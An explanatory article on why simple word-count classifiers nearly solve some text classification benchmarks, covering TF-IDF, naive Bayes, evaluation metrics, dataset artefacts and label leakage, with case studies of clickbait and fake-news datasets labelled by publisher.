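# Why simple word counts can nearly solve a text classification benchmark, and what such a score means

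## Word-count classifiers, benchmarks and ceilings

Text classification is the task of sorting texts into fixed categories, such as emails into spam and not spam, or headlines into sport and politics. Researchers compare programs on benchmarks, which are public collections of labelled texts with an agreed scoring method. On some benchmarks very simple programs get almost everything right, and the reason is not always obvious. For example, Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, trained a program to tell genuine news articles from fake ones using little more than which words each article contains and how often. It correctly classified 99.1% of articles outside its training data. Yet whether a news story is true depends on what happened in the world, and the program had no source of information about that except the article.

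The program also counted pairs of neighbouring words, which preserve a little of the word order, but the pairs hardly mattered. When Verma ran a closely related model on single words alone, it scored 0.980 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.981 when the pairs were included.

### Labelled data and its parts

A labelled dataset pairs each text with a category, called its label. Sometimes people read every text and choose its label. Often the builder of the dataset takes the label from something that came with the text, such as the website section where it appeared.

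The builder then divides the dataset. A program learns from the training part, which includes both texts and labels. Its developers run the finished program on the test part, giving it only the texts, and compare its answers with the labels. Many datasets also have a smaller development part for choosing between versions of a program, so that developers don't tune it on the test texts. Verma used 27,177 articles for training, 3,883 for development and 7,766 for the test.

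A separate test part guards against memorisation, since stored training texts do not help a program classify new ones. It does not guard against quirks of the whole collection. Builders usually divide a dataset at random, so the training and test parts share the same quirks. If all the sports headlines in a dataset come from a site that often opens headlines with "watch", for example, the word will be about as common in the sports headlines of both parts. A test score therefore estimates how well a program would do on more texts from the same collection, and is a good guide to real use only if the texts there are similar.

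### Two headlines as vectors

A classifier does arithmetic, so texts have to become numbers. The simplest method is the bag-of-words, which represents a text by the words it contains and how often each appears, ignoring their order. Take two invented headlines, "Bank sues bank over the merger" and "Singer wins the final". Together they contain eight different words: bank, final, merger, over, singer, sues, the, wins. Counting the words in that order gives each headline a list of numbers, called a vector, which is (2, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0) for the first and (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1) for the second.

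"Merger sues the bank over bank" has the same vector as the first headline. *Feature extraction*, from the manual of the widely used software library scikit-learn, illustrates this loss of word order with "This is the first document" and "Is this the first document?", a statement and a question with identical vectors. Counting word pairs distinguishes them, because "is this" occurs only in the question. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of words, so nearly every entry in a vector is zero. A word that never occurred in the training texts is ignored.

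In the raw counts, "the" has as much weight as "merger". TF-IDF reweights the counts so that words found in fewer texts count for more. The textbook formula, given in *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), multiplies term frequency by inverse document frequency. The term frequency is 1 + log₁₀(count) for a word that occurs in the text and 0 for a word that does not. The inverse document frequency is log₁₀(N/df), where N is the number of texts in the collection and df is the number containing the word. In a collection of two headlines, a word in only one of them has an inverse document frequency of log₁₀(2/1) = 0.301, and a word in both has log₁₀(2/2) = 0.

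| Word | Bank headline: count | Bank headline: TF-IDF | Singer headline: count | Singer headline: TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank | 2 | 0.392 | 0 | 0 |
| final | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.301 |
| merger | 1 | 0.301 | 0 | 0 |
| over | 1 | 0.301 | 0 | 0 |
| singer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.301 |
| sues | 1 | 0.301 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| wins | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.301 |

"The" now has a weight of zero, and the second "bank" adds much less than the first. Two headlines are too few to give "over" and "merger" different weights, but a larger collection would. If 1,000 of 10,000 headlines contained "over" and only 10 contained "merger", their inverse document frequencies would be 1 and 3.

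Software often uses a slightly different formula. The default in scikit-learn gives every word in a text a weight above zero and scales each vector to length 1, so "the" has a weight of 0.260 in the bank headline, compared with 0.365 for "merger" and 0.730 for "bank". Neither version uses the labels, so TF-IDF gives a rare word a high weight whether or not it helps to distinguish the classes.

### Linear classifiers and their larger rival

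A linear classifier gives each feature (here, each word) a weight, adds up the weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold. Suppose the classes are business and entertainment, and training has produced weights of +2 for "merger", +1 for "bank", +0.5 for "sues", −2 for "singer", −1 for "final", −0.5 for "wins" and 0 for the rest. Using raw counts, the bank headline adds up to 2 + 2 × 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 and the singer headline to −3.5. With the threshold at zero, the classifier assigns the first to business and the second to entertainment. Training adjusts the weights so that the sums for the training texts fall on the correct side of the threshold as far as possible. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine, the two most common methods, differ mainly in how they penalise mistakes. Under either method, a word contributes the same amount whatever words surround it, so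 "not" can add a weight of its own but cannot reverse the weight of "good".

Naive Bayes, an older method, gets its weights by counting words to measure how common each one is in the training texts of each class. It assigns a new text to the class in which that combination of words would be most probable, allowing for how common the class is overall. The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent of one another within a class, although "prime" makes "minister" much more likely. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a small example with three negative and two positive film reviews for training. The test review is "predictable with no fun". "Predictable" and "no" occur only in negative training reviews and "fun" only in a positive one, so the method labels the test review negative. Taking logarithms turns the calculation into a sum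 of one weight per word, which makes naive Bayes a linear classifier too.

When word-count classifiers are compared with a model that can fit far more complicated patterns, that model is usually a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer processes a text as a sequence and represents each word in a way that depends on the words around it, so "not" can change what "good" contributes. BERT, an early transformer still used as a standard comparison, has about 110 million adjustable numbers. The linear models in *Linear Classifier* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had between 50,000 and 15 million, and they were competitive with BERT on four of six sets of legal texts. One took 28 seconds to train on an ordinary processor, while an earlier study reported 3 hours 42 minutes for BERT on the same court cases.

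Those court cases also show that a model with greater capacity does not always do better. By default, BERT uses only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a document. Lin and colleagues found that BERT did worse than the linear models on the long cases with this default, but better when they split each case into segments. Without the linear models' scores for comparison, a practitioner could easily have accepted the poor BERT score as the best available.

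### Accuracy, F1 and ROC-AUC

Accuracy is the share of texts that a classifier labels correctly. Verma's program correctly flagged 3,536 fake articles and passed 4,162 genuine ones. It wrongly flagged 24 genuine articles and missed 44 fakes. It therefore labeled 7,698 of 7,766 articles correctly, an accuracy of 99.1%.

Accuracy misleads when one class is rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a pie company searching a million tweets for the 100 that mention its pies. A program that always answers "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of them. F1 avoids this problem by combining precision, the share of flagged items that belong to the class, with recall, the share of the class that the program flagged. It is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which stays close to the lower of the two, so a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 give an F1 of only 0.18. For the fake-news program, precision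 is 3,536/3,560 = 0.993, recall is 3,536/3,580 = 0.988 and F1 is 0.990. With more than two classes, researchers either average the F1 of each class (macro-F1) or pool all the decisions before computing F1 (micro-F1), which depends mostly on the largest classes.

Unlike accuracy and F1, ROC-AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two fake articles score 0.9 and 0.4 and two genuine ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the fake article scores higher in three of the four pairings, and the ROC-AUC is 0.75. A model with a perfect ROC-AUC can still mislabel many texts if its threshold is in the wrong place.

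### Artefacts, leaks, shortcuts and the ceiling

An artefact is a pattern that predicts the label in a dataset because of how the dataset was made, not because of the task. The word "watch" in the sports headlines above is an artefact because it marks the site they came from and has little to do with sport. It is also a provenance cue, which is a word, style or format that reveals where a text came from.

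A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the benchmark but fails when the artefact behind it is absent. For example, the rule "headlines with 'watch' are about sport" fails on a politics site that uses the word in headlines for its videos. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularised the term and suggests that shortcuts may be common to all learning systems, including animals. A dataset may well contain artefacts that a particular model does not use, since a shortcut is part of the model and not of the data.

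Label leakage occurs when the input contains information that reveals the label but would be missing in real use. If scraped headlines still carry the website's tag "Sport |", a program can copy the answer from the tag, but an editor would need it to sort headlines that have no tag yet. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, use "data leakage" more broadly, for any spurious relationship with the target arising from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. By that definition, they found leakage affecting 329 papers across 17 scientific fields. In research on predicting civil wars, every published claim that complex models clearly beat logistic regression failed once they corrected the leaks.

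The ceiling effect is a separate problem that can arise even on a flawless dataset. It occurs when scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates better systems from worse ones. Verma's two best linear models made 68 and 71 errors on the 7,766 test articles, a difference well within chance. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest observed score. Nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined were saturated. They add that saturation is not necessarily bad, because on a valid benchmark it can mean that the task is solved.

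### Three explanations for a near-perfect score

When a model that only counts words scores almost perfectly on a benchmark, it is hard to tell whether the benchmark is valid. Such a score has three possible explanations.

A word-count model may score well because the task is about vocabulary. Spam contains phrases such as "online pharmaceutical", and an article on epidemiology uses words that an article on embryology does not. In these cases, the words the model relies on are part of what makes the label correct, so a model that counts them is performing the intended task.

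The benchmark's builder may have collected the classes in different ways. Verma's genuine articles all came from one news agency and the fake ones from other publishers, so a model could separate them by house style instead of truth. Such differences tend to be spread over many words, and they stop being useful once the texts come from other sources.

Or the input may contain the answer, as with the leftover "Sport |" tag. A leak like this is usually a specific item that someone can find and delete. This case overlaps slightly with the previous one, since a news agency's name in an article marks its origin and, in a dataset built like Verma's, is very nearly the label.

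More than one of these explanations can apply to the same benchmark. A set of sports and politics headlines from two websites could have topic-specific vocabulary, two house styles and a tag left in by mistake. Deleting the tag would then barely lower the score, but this wouldn't show that the remaining score reflected the subject of the headlines, because the classifier could still use the difference in house style.

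## How weak word cues add up to near-perfect accuracy

A word-count model can classify a text correctly even when no single word reveals much about its class. If a word is twice as common in one class as in the other, seeing it once is weak evidence. But ten such words favoring the same class multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. Naive Bayes combines evidence this way, so it can get a near-perfect score from many weak cues.

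### The log-odds score

Call the two classes A and B. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a text belongs to A is P(A) × P(text | A) / P(text). P(A) is how common the class is, and P(text | A) is the probability of this particular text among the texts of class A. Dividing by the same expression for B cancels P(text):

P(A | text) / P(B | text) = P(A) / P(B) × P(text | A) / P(text | B)

Because naive Bayes treats words as independent within a class, P(text | A) is the product of the probabilities of its words, and the logarithm of the odds is a sum:

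log-odds of A = log(P(A) / P(B)) + Σ n(w) × log(P(w | A) / P(w | B))

Here n(w) is the number of times the word w occurs in the text, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The classifier assigns the text to A if the total is above zero and to B if it is below.

Suppose A is clickbait (headlines written to lure readers into clicking) and B is ordinary news, with equal numbers of each. The table shows the score for the headline "What the judge told the dog", calculated with natural logarithms. The headline and word frequencies are invented.

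| Word | Count | Per 10,000 words of clickbait | Per 10,000 words of news | Log ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| what | 1 | 60 | 20 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| the | 2 | 300 | 150 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| judge | 1 | 2 | 16 | −2.079 | −2.079 |
| told | 1 | 6 | 12 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| dog | 1 | 20 | 5 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Total | | | | | 1.099 |

The total is the logarithm of 3, so the odds of clickbait are 3 to 1 and its probability is 75%. "Judge" is the strongest cue, at 8 to 1 in favour of news, but the other words together outweigh it. The result also depends on the balance of the classes. If only one headline in ten were clickbait, the first term of the formula would be log(0.1/0.9) = −2.197. The total would then be −1.099, and the classifier would label the headline news.

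A word that never occurred in one class during training would have a probability of zero there, and a single zero cancels all the other evidence. The film review "predictable with no fun" from the previous section would have a probability of zero in both classes, because each class lacks at least one of its words. Jurafsky and Martin avoid this by adding 1 to every word count before computing the probabilities. The review is then classified as negative, at odds of about 1.9 to 1.

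### The best possible accuracy

A classifier's best possible accuracy depends on how much the two classes overlap. *Stop Clickbait* (Chakraborty, Paranjape and colleagues, 2016) compared clickbait with ordinary headlines from a different publisher. Stop words (very common words such as "the" and "you") made up 45% of the words in the clickbait and 18% of those in the ordinary headlines. If the classes are equally common and you know only whether one randomly chosen word from a headline is a stop word, the best rule is to guess "clickbait" if it is and "ordinary" if it isn't. This rule is right for 45% of clickbait and 82% of ordinary headlines, or 63.5% overall.

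The general formula uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For the single word it is (|0.45 − 0.18| + |0.55 − 0.82|)/2 = 0.27. With equally common classes,

best accuracy = (1 + total variation distance) / 2

which again gives 63.5%. The derivation in Nielsen (2014), in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*, starts from the fact that the best classifier always picks the more probable class. If a text has probability p in one class and q in the other, the classifier's chance of error on that text is the smaller of p/2 and q/2. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their difference. Adding up over all possible texts gives an error of 1/2 minus half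 the total variation distance. No model can do better from the text alone, however large it is.

This distance is hard to compute for whole texts because there are so many possible texts. The Bhattacharyya coefficient, r, is simpler to compute and gives a bound. It measures how much two distributions overlap, and equals the sum of √(pq) over the vocabulary, where p and q are a word's probabilities in the two classes. It is 1 if the classes use every word equally often and 0 if they share no words.

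The smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product, so with balanced classes the best classifier's error on one word is at most r/2, where r is the overlap between the classes. If a text has n independent words, their probabilities multiply, and so do the square roots. The overlap therefore falls to rⁿ, and the error is at most rⁿ/2. With r = 0.7 and n = 10, the error is at most about 1.4%. It could be much lower, but *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) gives an inequality that puts the minimum at about 0.02% in this example.

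An r of 0.7 means that the classes have quite different vocabularies. Longer texts need much smaller differences:

| r | Highest possible accuracy from one word | Independent words needed to guarantee at least 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 85.7% | 11 |
| 0.90 | 71.8% | 38 |
| 0.95 | 65.6% | 77 |
| 0.99 | 57.1% | 390 |

The articles in Verma's fake-news dataset averaged 415 words. At r = 0.99, a single word would classify an article little better than a coin toss, but 415 independent words would allow an accuracy of at least 99.2%. Two classes can therefore have very similar word probabilities and still be almost perfectly distinguishable as whole texts. This calculation does not explain Verma's 99.1%, because the words in an article are far from independent and a trained model has to estimate their probabilities from examples.

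### A rule that only counts stop words

Headlines are much shorter, but the clickbait averages show the same effect. Chakraborty and colleagues found an average of 10 words in clickbait headlines and 7 in ordinary ones. We can assume that every headline has the average length for its class, and that each word independently has a 45% chance of being a stop word in clickbait and an 18% chance in ordinary headlines. We can then test the rule "three or more stop words means clickbait".

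A clickbait headline has no stop words with probability 0.55¹⁰ = 0.003, exactly one with probability 0.021 and exactly two with probability 0.076. The rule therefore misses the 10.0% of clickbait headlines with two or fewer stop words and catches the other 90.0%. For an ordinary headline, the probabilities of zero, one and two stop words are 0.249, 0.383 and 0.252, so the rule correctly passes 88.5%. With equal numbers of each class, it is right about 89% of the time without using any information about the headlines' topics.

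Part of this accuracy comes from length. The rule doesn't measure length directly, but a longer headline has more chances to contain stop words. If clickbait headlines also had 7 words, the same rule would be right only 78% of the time.

A strong cue helps less if it is rare. Chakraborty and colleagues found contractions such as "you'll" in nearly 22% of clickbait headlines and 0.6% of ordinary ones, so a contraction multiplies the odds of clickbait by about 37. But most clickbait headlines have no contractions, so a rule based only on them would be right about 61% of the time, slightly less often than a guess from one random word.

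The 89% is calculated from averages, but real headlines vary in length and repeat set phrases. Stop words usually predict less than this. Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, tested the log-ratio sum on six balanced datasets, using only stop words. It was right 57.5% of the time on yes/no questions about a passage and 70.4% on Yelp reviews, and its accuracy on the other four datasets, of film reviews and tweets, fell in between. BERT, trained only on each text's stop words in random order, reached 77.3% on Yelp. These results are above the 50% expected from guessing but far below the 97.6% that BERT achieved on Yelp with the full reviews. One likely reason is that the positive and negative texts in each review dataset came from the same platform, so they differed less in writing style than texts from two publishers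 would.

### Words that repeat the same evidence

The evidence from words in real text overlaps, and naive Bayes ignores this. Suppose "prime" and "minister" always occur together in a set of headlines, and the pair favours politics over sport by 4 to 1. The classifier treats the words as two separate pieces of evidence and multiplies their odds to get 16 to 1. It therefore gives politics a probability of 94% instead of the correct 80%, but it still chooses the more likely category.

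Double counting causes an error only when another word in the headline favours sport by between 4 to 1 and 16 to 1. The classifier then chooses politics when it should choose sport. If the other word favours sport by only 2 to 1, politics wins with or without the double counting, and if it favours sport by 20 to 1, sport wins either way. Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, analysed this case of a duplicated feature combined with an independent one. Across all possible strengths of the two pieces of evidence, the classifier and the best rule disagree in about a tenth of the combinations.

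The probabilities can be very wrong without changing the answer. Domingos and Pazzani give the example of a text that has a 0.51 probability of belonging to a class, which naive Bayes estimates as 0.99. The estimate is useless as a measure of confidence, but it still leads to the best available decision. They also compared naive Bayes with a decision-tree program on 28 datasets, such as medical and voting records. Naive Bayes was more accurate on 19, although many of the datasets had strongly dependent features. The average dependence between features explained only 4% of the variation in the accuracy difference between the two programs.

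The overconfidence gets worse as texts get longer. Bennett's *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes' Posterior Estimates* presents evidence that the probabilities approach 0 or 1 exponentially with document length, because the model treats each added word as new information even when it mostly duplicates information from earlier words. A naive Bayes probability of 0.9999 for a long article is therefore weak evidence that the article was easy to classify.

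Dependence between words does reduce accuracy somewhat. In Verma's experiment, naive Bayes reached an F1 of 0.956, compared with 0.990 for the best linear model. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine fit all the weights together, so they can split the weight between "prime" and "minister" instead of counting the same evidence twice. Naive Bayes can also set its threshold in the wrong place. Domingos and Pazzani show that if a text belongs to a class whenever it has at least 8 of 25 features, naive Bayes wrongly accepts texts with only 6 or 7, even after training on every possible combination. Adding a suitable constant to the score fixes this.

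### One decisive word or many weak ones

A single word can produce a near-maximum score. In Verma's data, the name of the news agency appeared in 99.2% of genuine articles and 0.04% of fake ones, so its presence multiplied the odds that an article was genuine by about 2,500. Eleven words that are each twice as common in genuine articles would together have nearly the same effect if they were independent, since 2¹¹ is 2,048.

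A single giveaway word and many weak cues can produce the same accuracy, but they respond differently to cleaning. If the agency's name were the only difference between the classes, deleting it would reduce any classifier to guessing. When the evidence is spread over hundreds of words, deleting the strongest of them leaves the rest. With r = 0.99, cutting a 415-word article to 208 words removes half of the evidence but raises the error bound only from 0.8% to 6.2%.

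Retraining after a strong word is deleted further reduces the loss in accuracy, because weaker words that duplicated it get larger weights. When Verma deleted the 1,000 single words with the largest weights, F1 fell only from 0.981 to 0.926. Deleting words therefore works well for removing a leaked name or tag but poorly for removing a publisher's style. Deleting enough words to remove the style would also remove much of the vocabulary that the articles need to describe their subjects.

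### When source and label always coincide

If every genuine article in a dataset comes from one agency and every fake article comes from another publisher, the rules "genuine if the agency published it" and "genuine if it is true" both classify every article correctly. They would give different labels only to a false story from the agency or a true story from another publisher, and the dataset contains neither.

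Training compares a model's answers with the labels. Both rules give the same answer for every article, so they make the same number of errors, and training can't distinguish the rule the dataset's builder intended from the other one. Collecting more articles in the same way doesn't help, and neither does testing on a random part of the data, because both rules fit those articles too. Verma calls this an identifiability problem and argues that a model will learn whichever rule is easier to extract, which is usually the publisher's style.

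The problem remains when source and label almost always match. If 1% of the articles were exceptions, the publisher rule would still be 99% accurate. A model would gain at most one percentage point by learning to judge truth instead, which is much harder. And if the dataset's builder labelled articles by publisher without reading them, an accurate story from a distrusted site would carry the label "fake", and training would penalise a model for judging it true.

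This argument does not prove that every model trained on such data relies on the source. A person who read the dataset's description would know which rule was meant, and a model with knowledge from earlier training might be more likely to learn that rule, but that knowledge would have to come from outside the dataset. To find out which rule a model has learned, a researcher needs articles for which the two rules give different answers, such as true and false stories from the same publisher.

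### Order, negation and outside facts

If each class produced every word independently, with the same probabilities at each position, word order would contain no information about the class, and Avital and colleagues show that counting the words would lose nothing. Real language doesn't work this way. If the task is to say whether City won, a word-count model will give the same answer for "City beat United" and "United beat City", because their counts are identical, and will get exactly one right. Counting pairs of adjacent words solves this example but does not help when the important words are far apart.

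Negation causes similar trouble. Jurafsky and Martin describe a common remedy, which is to add the prefix "NOT_" to every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark. "Didn't like this movie" then contains "NOT_like", which can have its own negative weight. They report that this simple method works quite well in practice, but the next punctuation mark is only a rough guide to where the negation ends. "Not funny but clever" and "not clever but funny" still have identical counts, because the method marks both adjectives as negated in each phrase. A comma before "but" would make the counts differ.

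Facts outside the text are a harder limit, because a better representation of the words can't supply them. The sentence "Unemployment fell to 4% last month" may be true in one month and false in the next, but a classifier that sees only the sentence must give it the same label both times. To check the claim, a model would need the publication date and the official figures.

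## Headlines labelled by their publisher

The clickbait averages in the previous section come from a dataset that Chakraborty and colleagues built while developing a browser extension to warn readers about clickbait on any news site. For this they needed many examples of both clickbait and ordinary headlines. They took the two kinds from different websites, which creates the same problem as in Verma's fake-news data.

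### Wikinews and five clickbait sites

The ordinary headlines come from Wikinews, a news site written by a community of contributors, who must verify each article before publication and have a style guide for headlines. Chakraborty and colleagues considered these checks strict enough to treat the headlines of all 18,513 articles in a Wikinews collection as non-clickbait, without having anyone label them.

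The clickbait came from five sites that publish a lot of it: BuzzFeed, Upworthy, ViralNova, Scoopwhoop and ViralStories. The researchers downloaded 8,069 articles in September 2015 and asked six volunteers to label the headlines, with at least three labelling each one. A majority called 7,623 of them clickbait. The researchers dropped the other 446 and picked 7,500 headlines at random from each class.

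The 446 rejected headlines were probably the most informative in the collection. They included articles from BuzzFeed's news section, which mostly reads like a traditional newspaper. A program that had learned to recognise BuzzFeed instead of clickbait would have got these wrong. Without them, the publisher determines the label of every headline in the dataset. Keeping them would not have solved the problem, because the rule "clickbait if it comes from one of the five sites" would still be right 97% of the time in a set of 7,623 clickbait headlines, 446 rejected ones and 7,500 from Wikinews.

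The volunteers agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Crowdsourcing a Large Corpus of Clickbait on Twitter*, Potthast, Gollub and colleagues (2018) doubt that this means much. They call the collection method "reputation-based" and suspect that annotators who could tell where a headline came from were partly judging the site. They also quote the builder of a similar dataset, who attributed its high agreement to the headlines having arrived already sorted into clear categories.

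### How the two classes differ

Chakraborty and colleagues measured large differences between their two classes:

| Measure | Clickbait | Wikinews |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines with a contraction such as "you'll" | 22% | 0.6% |
| Headlines with one of the 40 most common subjects in their class | 62% | 16% |
| Headlines with one of their class's most repeated words or phrases (the top 0.05%) | 65% | 19% |
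| Average word length | 4.5 characters | 6 characters |

Most people would recognise some of the repeated phrases as clickbait, such as "can we guess your" and "what happens when". Wikinews has its own formulas, including "dies at age" and "kills at least". The headlines also differ in topic. The 20 most common subjects in the clickbait include "dog", "girls" and "photos", while those in Wikinews include "earthquake", "court" and "Iran". Being about a dog doesn't make a headline clickbait, but a program trained on this data will tend to label it that way.

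The researchers' best classifier, a support vector machine that can also fit non-linear patterns, used 14 features. These included headline length, contractions, exaggerated words and scores for how typical a headline's phrases were of each class. It was right 93% of the time, and the phrase scores alone gave 89%. A fixed list of bait phrases from an existing browser plugin, Downworthy, reached 76%. Four measurements of sentence structure did about as well, at 77%, although none of them refers to what the headline promises or withholds. They were headline length, average word length, the ratio of stop words to other words, and the longest distance between two grammatically linked words.

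### The 32,000-headline version

Much of the later work uses a larger version of the dataset. *Diving Deep into Clickbaits* (Rony, Hassan and Yousuf, 2017) reports that it has 15,999 clickbait headlines and 16,001 others, from ten outlets. Apache SystemDS's *Clickbait Dataset*, which describes a widely shared copy, lists the clickbait sources as the original five sites and Thatscoop, and the ordinary sources as Wikinews, the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and *The Hindu*. The ordinary headlines therefore no longer share a single house style, but no outlet appears in both classes, so the publisher still reveals the label.

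It is less clear who checked these labels. Rony and colleagues write that at least three volunteers labelled every headline. Potthast and colleagues put a question mark next to the agreement figure for this version, and *Click it or Leave it* (Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues, 2026) describes its collection method as undocumented. Different subsets are also in circulation. For example, *Headlines_train*, from mdsr, a teaching package for the programming language R, has 18,360 training headlines left after someone filtered out language unsuitable for classrooms.

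Rony and colleagues got 97.6% accuracy on the 32,000 headlines with a model that ignores word order. It represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, averages the lists for all the words in a headline and gives the average to a linear classifier. This sounds more complicated than counting words, but the result is nearly the same. If a headline has n words with vectors u₁ to uₙ, and the classifier's weights are v, the score before adding a constant is

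v · (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n = (v · u₁ + … + v · uₙ)/n

Each product v · u is a single number that depends only on the word itself, not on the words around it. The model is therefore a linear word-count classifier that divides its total by the length of the headline. Unlike plain counts, it gives similar weights to words with similar vectors, which helps with words that are rare in the training data. When Rony and colleagues learned the vectors beforehand from a large collection of Facebook posts and news articles, accuracy rose to 98.3%.

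*ClickGuard* (Chawla, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) combined BERT, a transformer, with counts of surface features and reached 96.93% on the same 32,000 headlines. It divided the data differently from Rony and colleagues, so the order of the two results is not important, but nine years of progress in language models produced no visible gain. The surface features alone gave 88%, close to the 89% calculated in the previous section for a rule that only counts stop words. The 18 features included the numbers of pronouns, nouns, question marks and characters, and none identified a particular word.

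Scores fall when the data also contains headlines from elsewhere. Michaluk and colleagues mixed the 32,000 headlines with two other collections, one of them labelled by human raters, and drew a balanced sample of 40,000. TF-IDF with a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) was right 83.2% of the time. Their best model, which added 15 hand-designed features to numerical representations from an OpenAI language model, reached 91.0%. *Clickbait detection* (Kuntur, Ningrum and colleagues, 2026) used a similar mixture with fewer features and reports an F1 of 0.857. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose language model given only a few examples in its instructions, had an F1 of 0.84 in Michaluk and colleagues' tests. So better models have room to outperform word counts on the mixture, unlike on the 32,000 headlines alone.

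### Rating each post separately

Potthast and colleagues built the Webis-Clickbait-17 corpus to avoid labelling posts by their publisher's reputation. They recorded five months of posts, starting in December 2016, from the 27 news publishers whose English-language posts Twitter users shared most. To stop the busiest publishers from dominating, they sampled at most ten posts per publisher per day, for a total of 38,517. Five crowd workers then rated each post on a four-point scale from "not" to "heavily" clickbaiting.

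The 32,000-headline dataset puts BuzzFeed in one class and the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* in the other. In the Webis corpus, each of them has posts in both classes. BuzzFeed and Breitbart posted noticeably more clickbait than the other publishers, so the publisher is still a weak cue. Webis, the research group behind the corpus, counts 9,276 posts (24%) as clickbait by majority, so a program that always answers "not clickbait" would be right about 76% of the time.

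*The Clickbait Challenge 2017* (Potthast, Gollub and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of a competition between thirteen teams on this corpus. The winner, a neural network that reads words in order, had an accuracy of 85.6% and an F1 of 0.683. An ensemble of linear models came close, with 84.7% and 0.638, although it also used text from the linked article. The organisers warn that the F1 scores of around 0.95 on the Chakraborty data "must be taken with a grain of salt". According to *Te Ahorré Un Click* (Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto, 2025), the best F1 on Webis-Clickbait-17 has since risen to 0.74, achieved by RoBERTa, a transformer closely related to BERT.

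Chawla and colleagues recently reported a much higher accuracy, 94.39%, on Webis-Clickbait-17, but the figure is not comparable because the data they describe doesn't match the corpus. They describe 22,033 posts, of which 15,536 are clickbait, more than Webis counts in the whole corpus. They also name *The Hindu* and *National Geographic* as sources, and neither is among the corpus's 27 publishers.

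Scores on this corpus are lower for several reasons besides the missing publisher cue. The raters often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.36 even after the researchers merged the four ratings into two classes. No program can reliably predict a label that depends on which five people happened to rate the post. Twitter posts also differ from headlines, and F1 tends to be lower for a rare class.

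Two newer datasets help separate these explanations. Mordecki and colleagues sampled 3,500 Spanish-language posts from 18 media outlets for the TA1C dataset. They gave their three annotators a precise definition of clickbait and detailed rules for difficult cases, which raised the kappa to 0.825. In *What Makes You CLIC*, Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues (2025) collected 2,907 Croatian headlines from 30 news sites. Five annotators labelled each headline, with a kappa of 0.53. The table compares simple models with transformers on each dataset.

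| Dataset | What set the label | Word-count or linear model | Model with a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 headlines | Publisher | 0.976 (accuracy) | 0.969 (accuracy) |
| Webis-Clickbait-17 | Five raters | 0.638 (F1) | 0.74 (F1) |
| TA1C (Spanish) | Three raters | 0.61 (F1) | 0.84 (F1) |
| CLIC (Croatian) | Five raters | 0.67 (F1) | 0.78 (F1) |

The TA1C result is the most useful because disagreement between annotators can't explain the low score. Its annotators agreed with each other about as well as Chakraborty and colleagues' volunteers did, yet TF-IDF with boosted decision trees reached an F1 of only 0.61. However, the TA1C models had 2,100 training examples, while Rony and colleagues' had almost 29,000. A small training set hurts a word-count model more than a transformer, which has already learned a lot about the language from other text. But training set size probably doesn't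 fully explain the low score, since the teams in the Clickbait Challenge had 19,538 training posts and also scored far below the maximum.

### The Onion and HuffPost

Labelling by publisher does not always lead to a near-perfect score. *Large-scale news headline quality analysis* describes tests on 57.5 million headlines, each labelled according to experts' ratings of the whole website that published it. An ensemble of simple classifiers was right 88.1% of the time, and DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, was right 90.3% of the time. A low-rated site may publish many ordinary headlines, all of which are labelled "low quality".

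A better-known case is the sarcasm dataset from *Sarcasm Detection using Hybrid Neural Network* (Misra and Arora, 2019), which combines sarcastic headlines from The Onion, a satirical news site, with serious ones from HuffPost. The original version has 26,709 headlines, and a later one, used in *Interpretable Multi-Head Self-Attention model for Sarcasm Detection in social media* (2021), has 28,619. *News Category Dataset* (2022) explains that the serious headlines are a random sample from a larger HuffPost collection. Misra and Arora considered the labels cleaner than those on Twitter posts because The Onion exists to publish sarcastic news. But this also means that the headlines labelled sarcastic are exactly the ones from The Onion.

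Even so, the two publishers seem harder to tell apart than Wikinews and BuzzFeed. *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (2025) reports that an existing neural sarcasm detector reached 84.9% accuracy in Misra and Arora's experiments. That is well below the 97.6% that averaged word vectors reached on clickbait, although the comparison is loose because both the models and the data differ.

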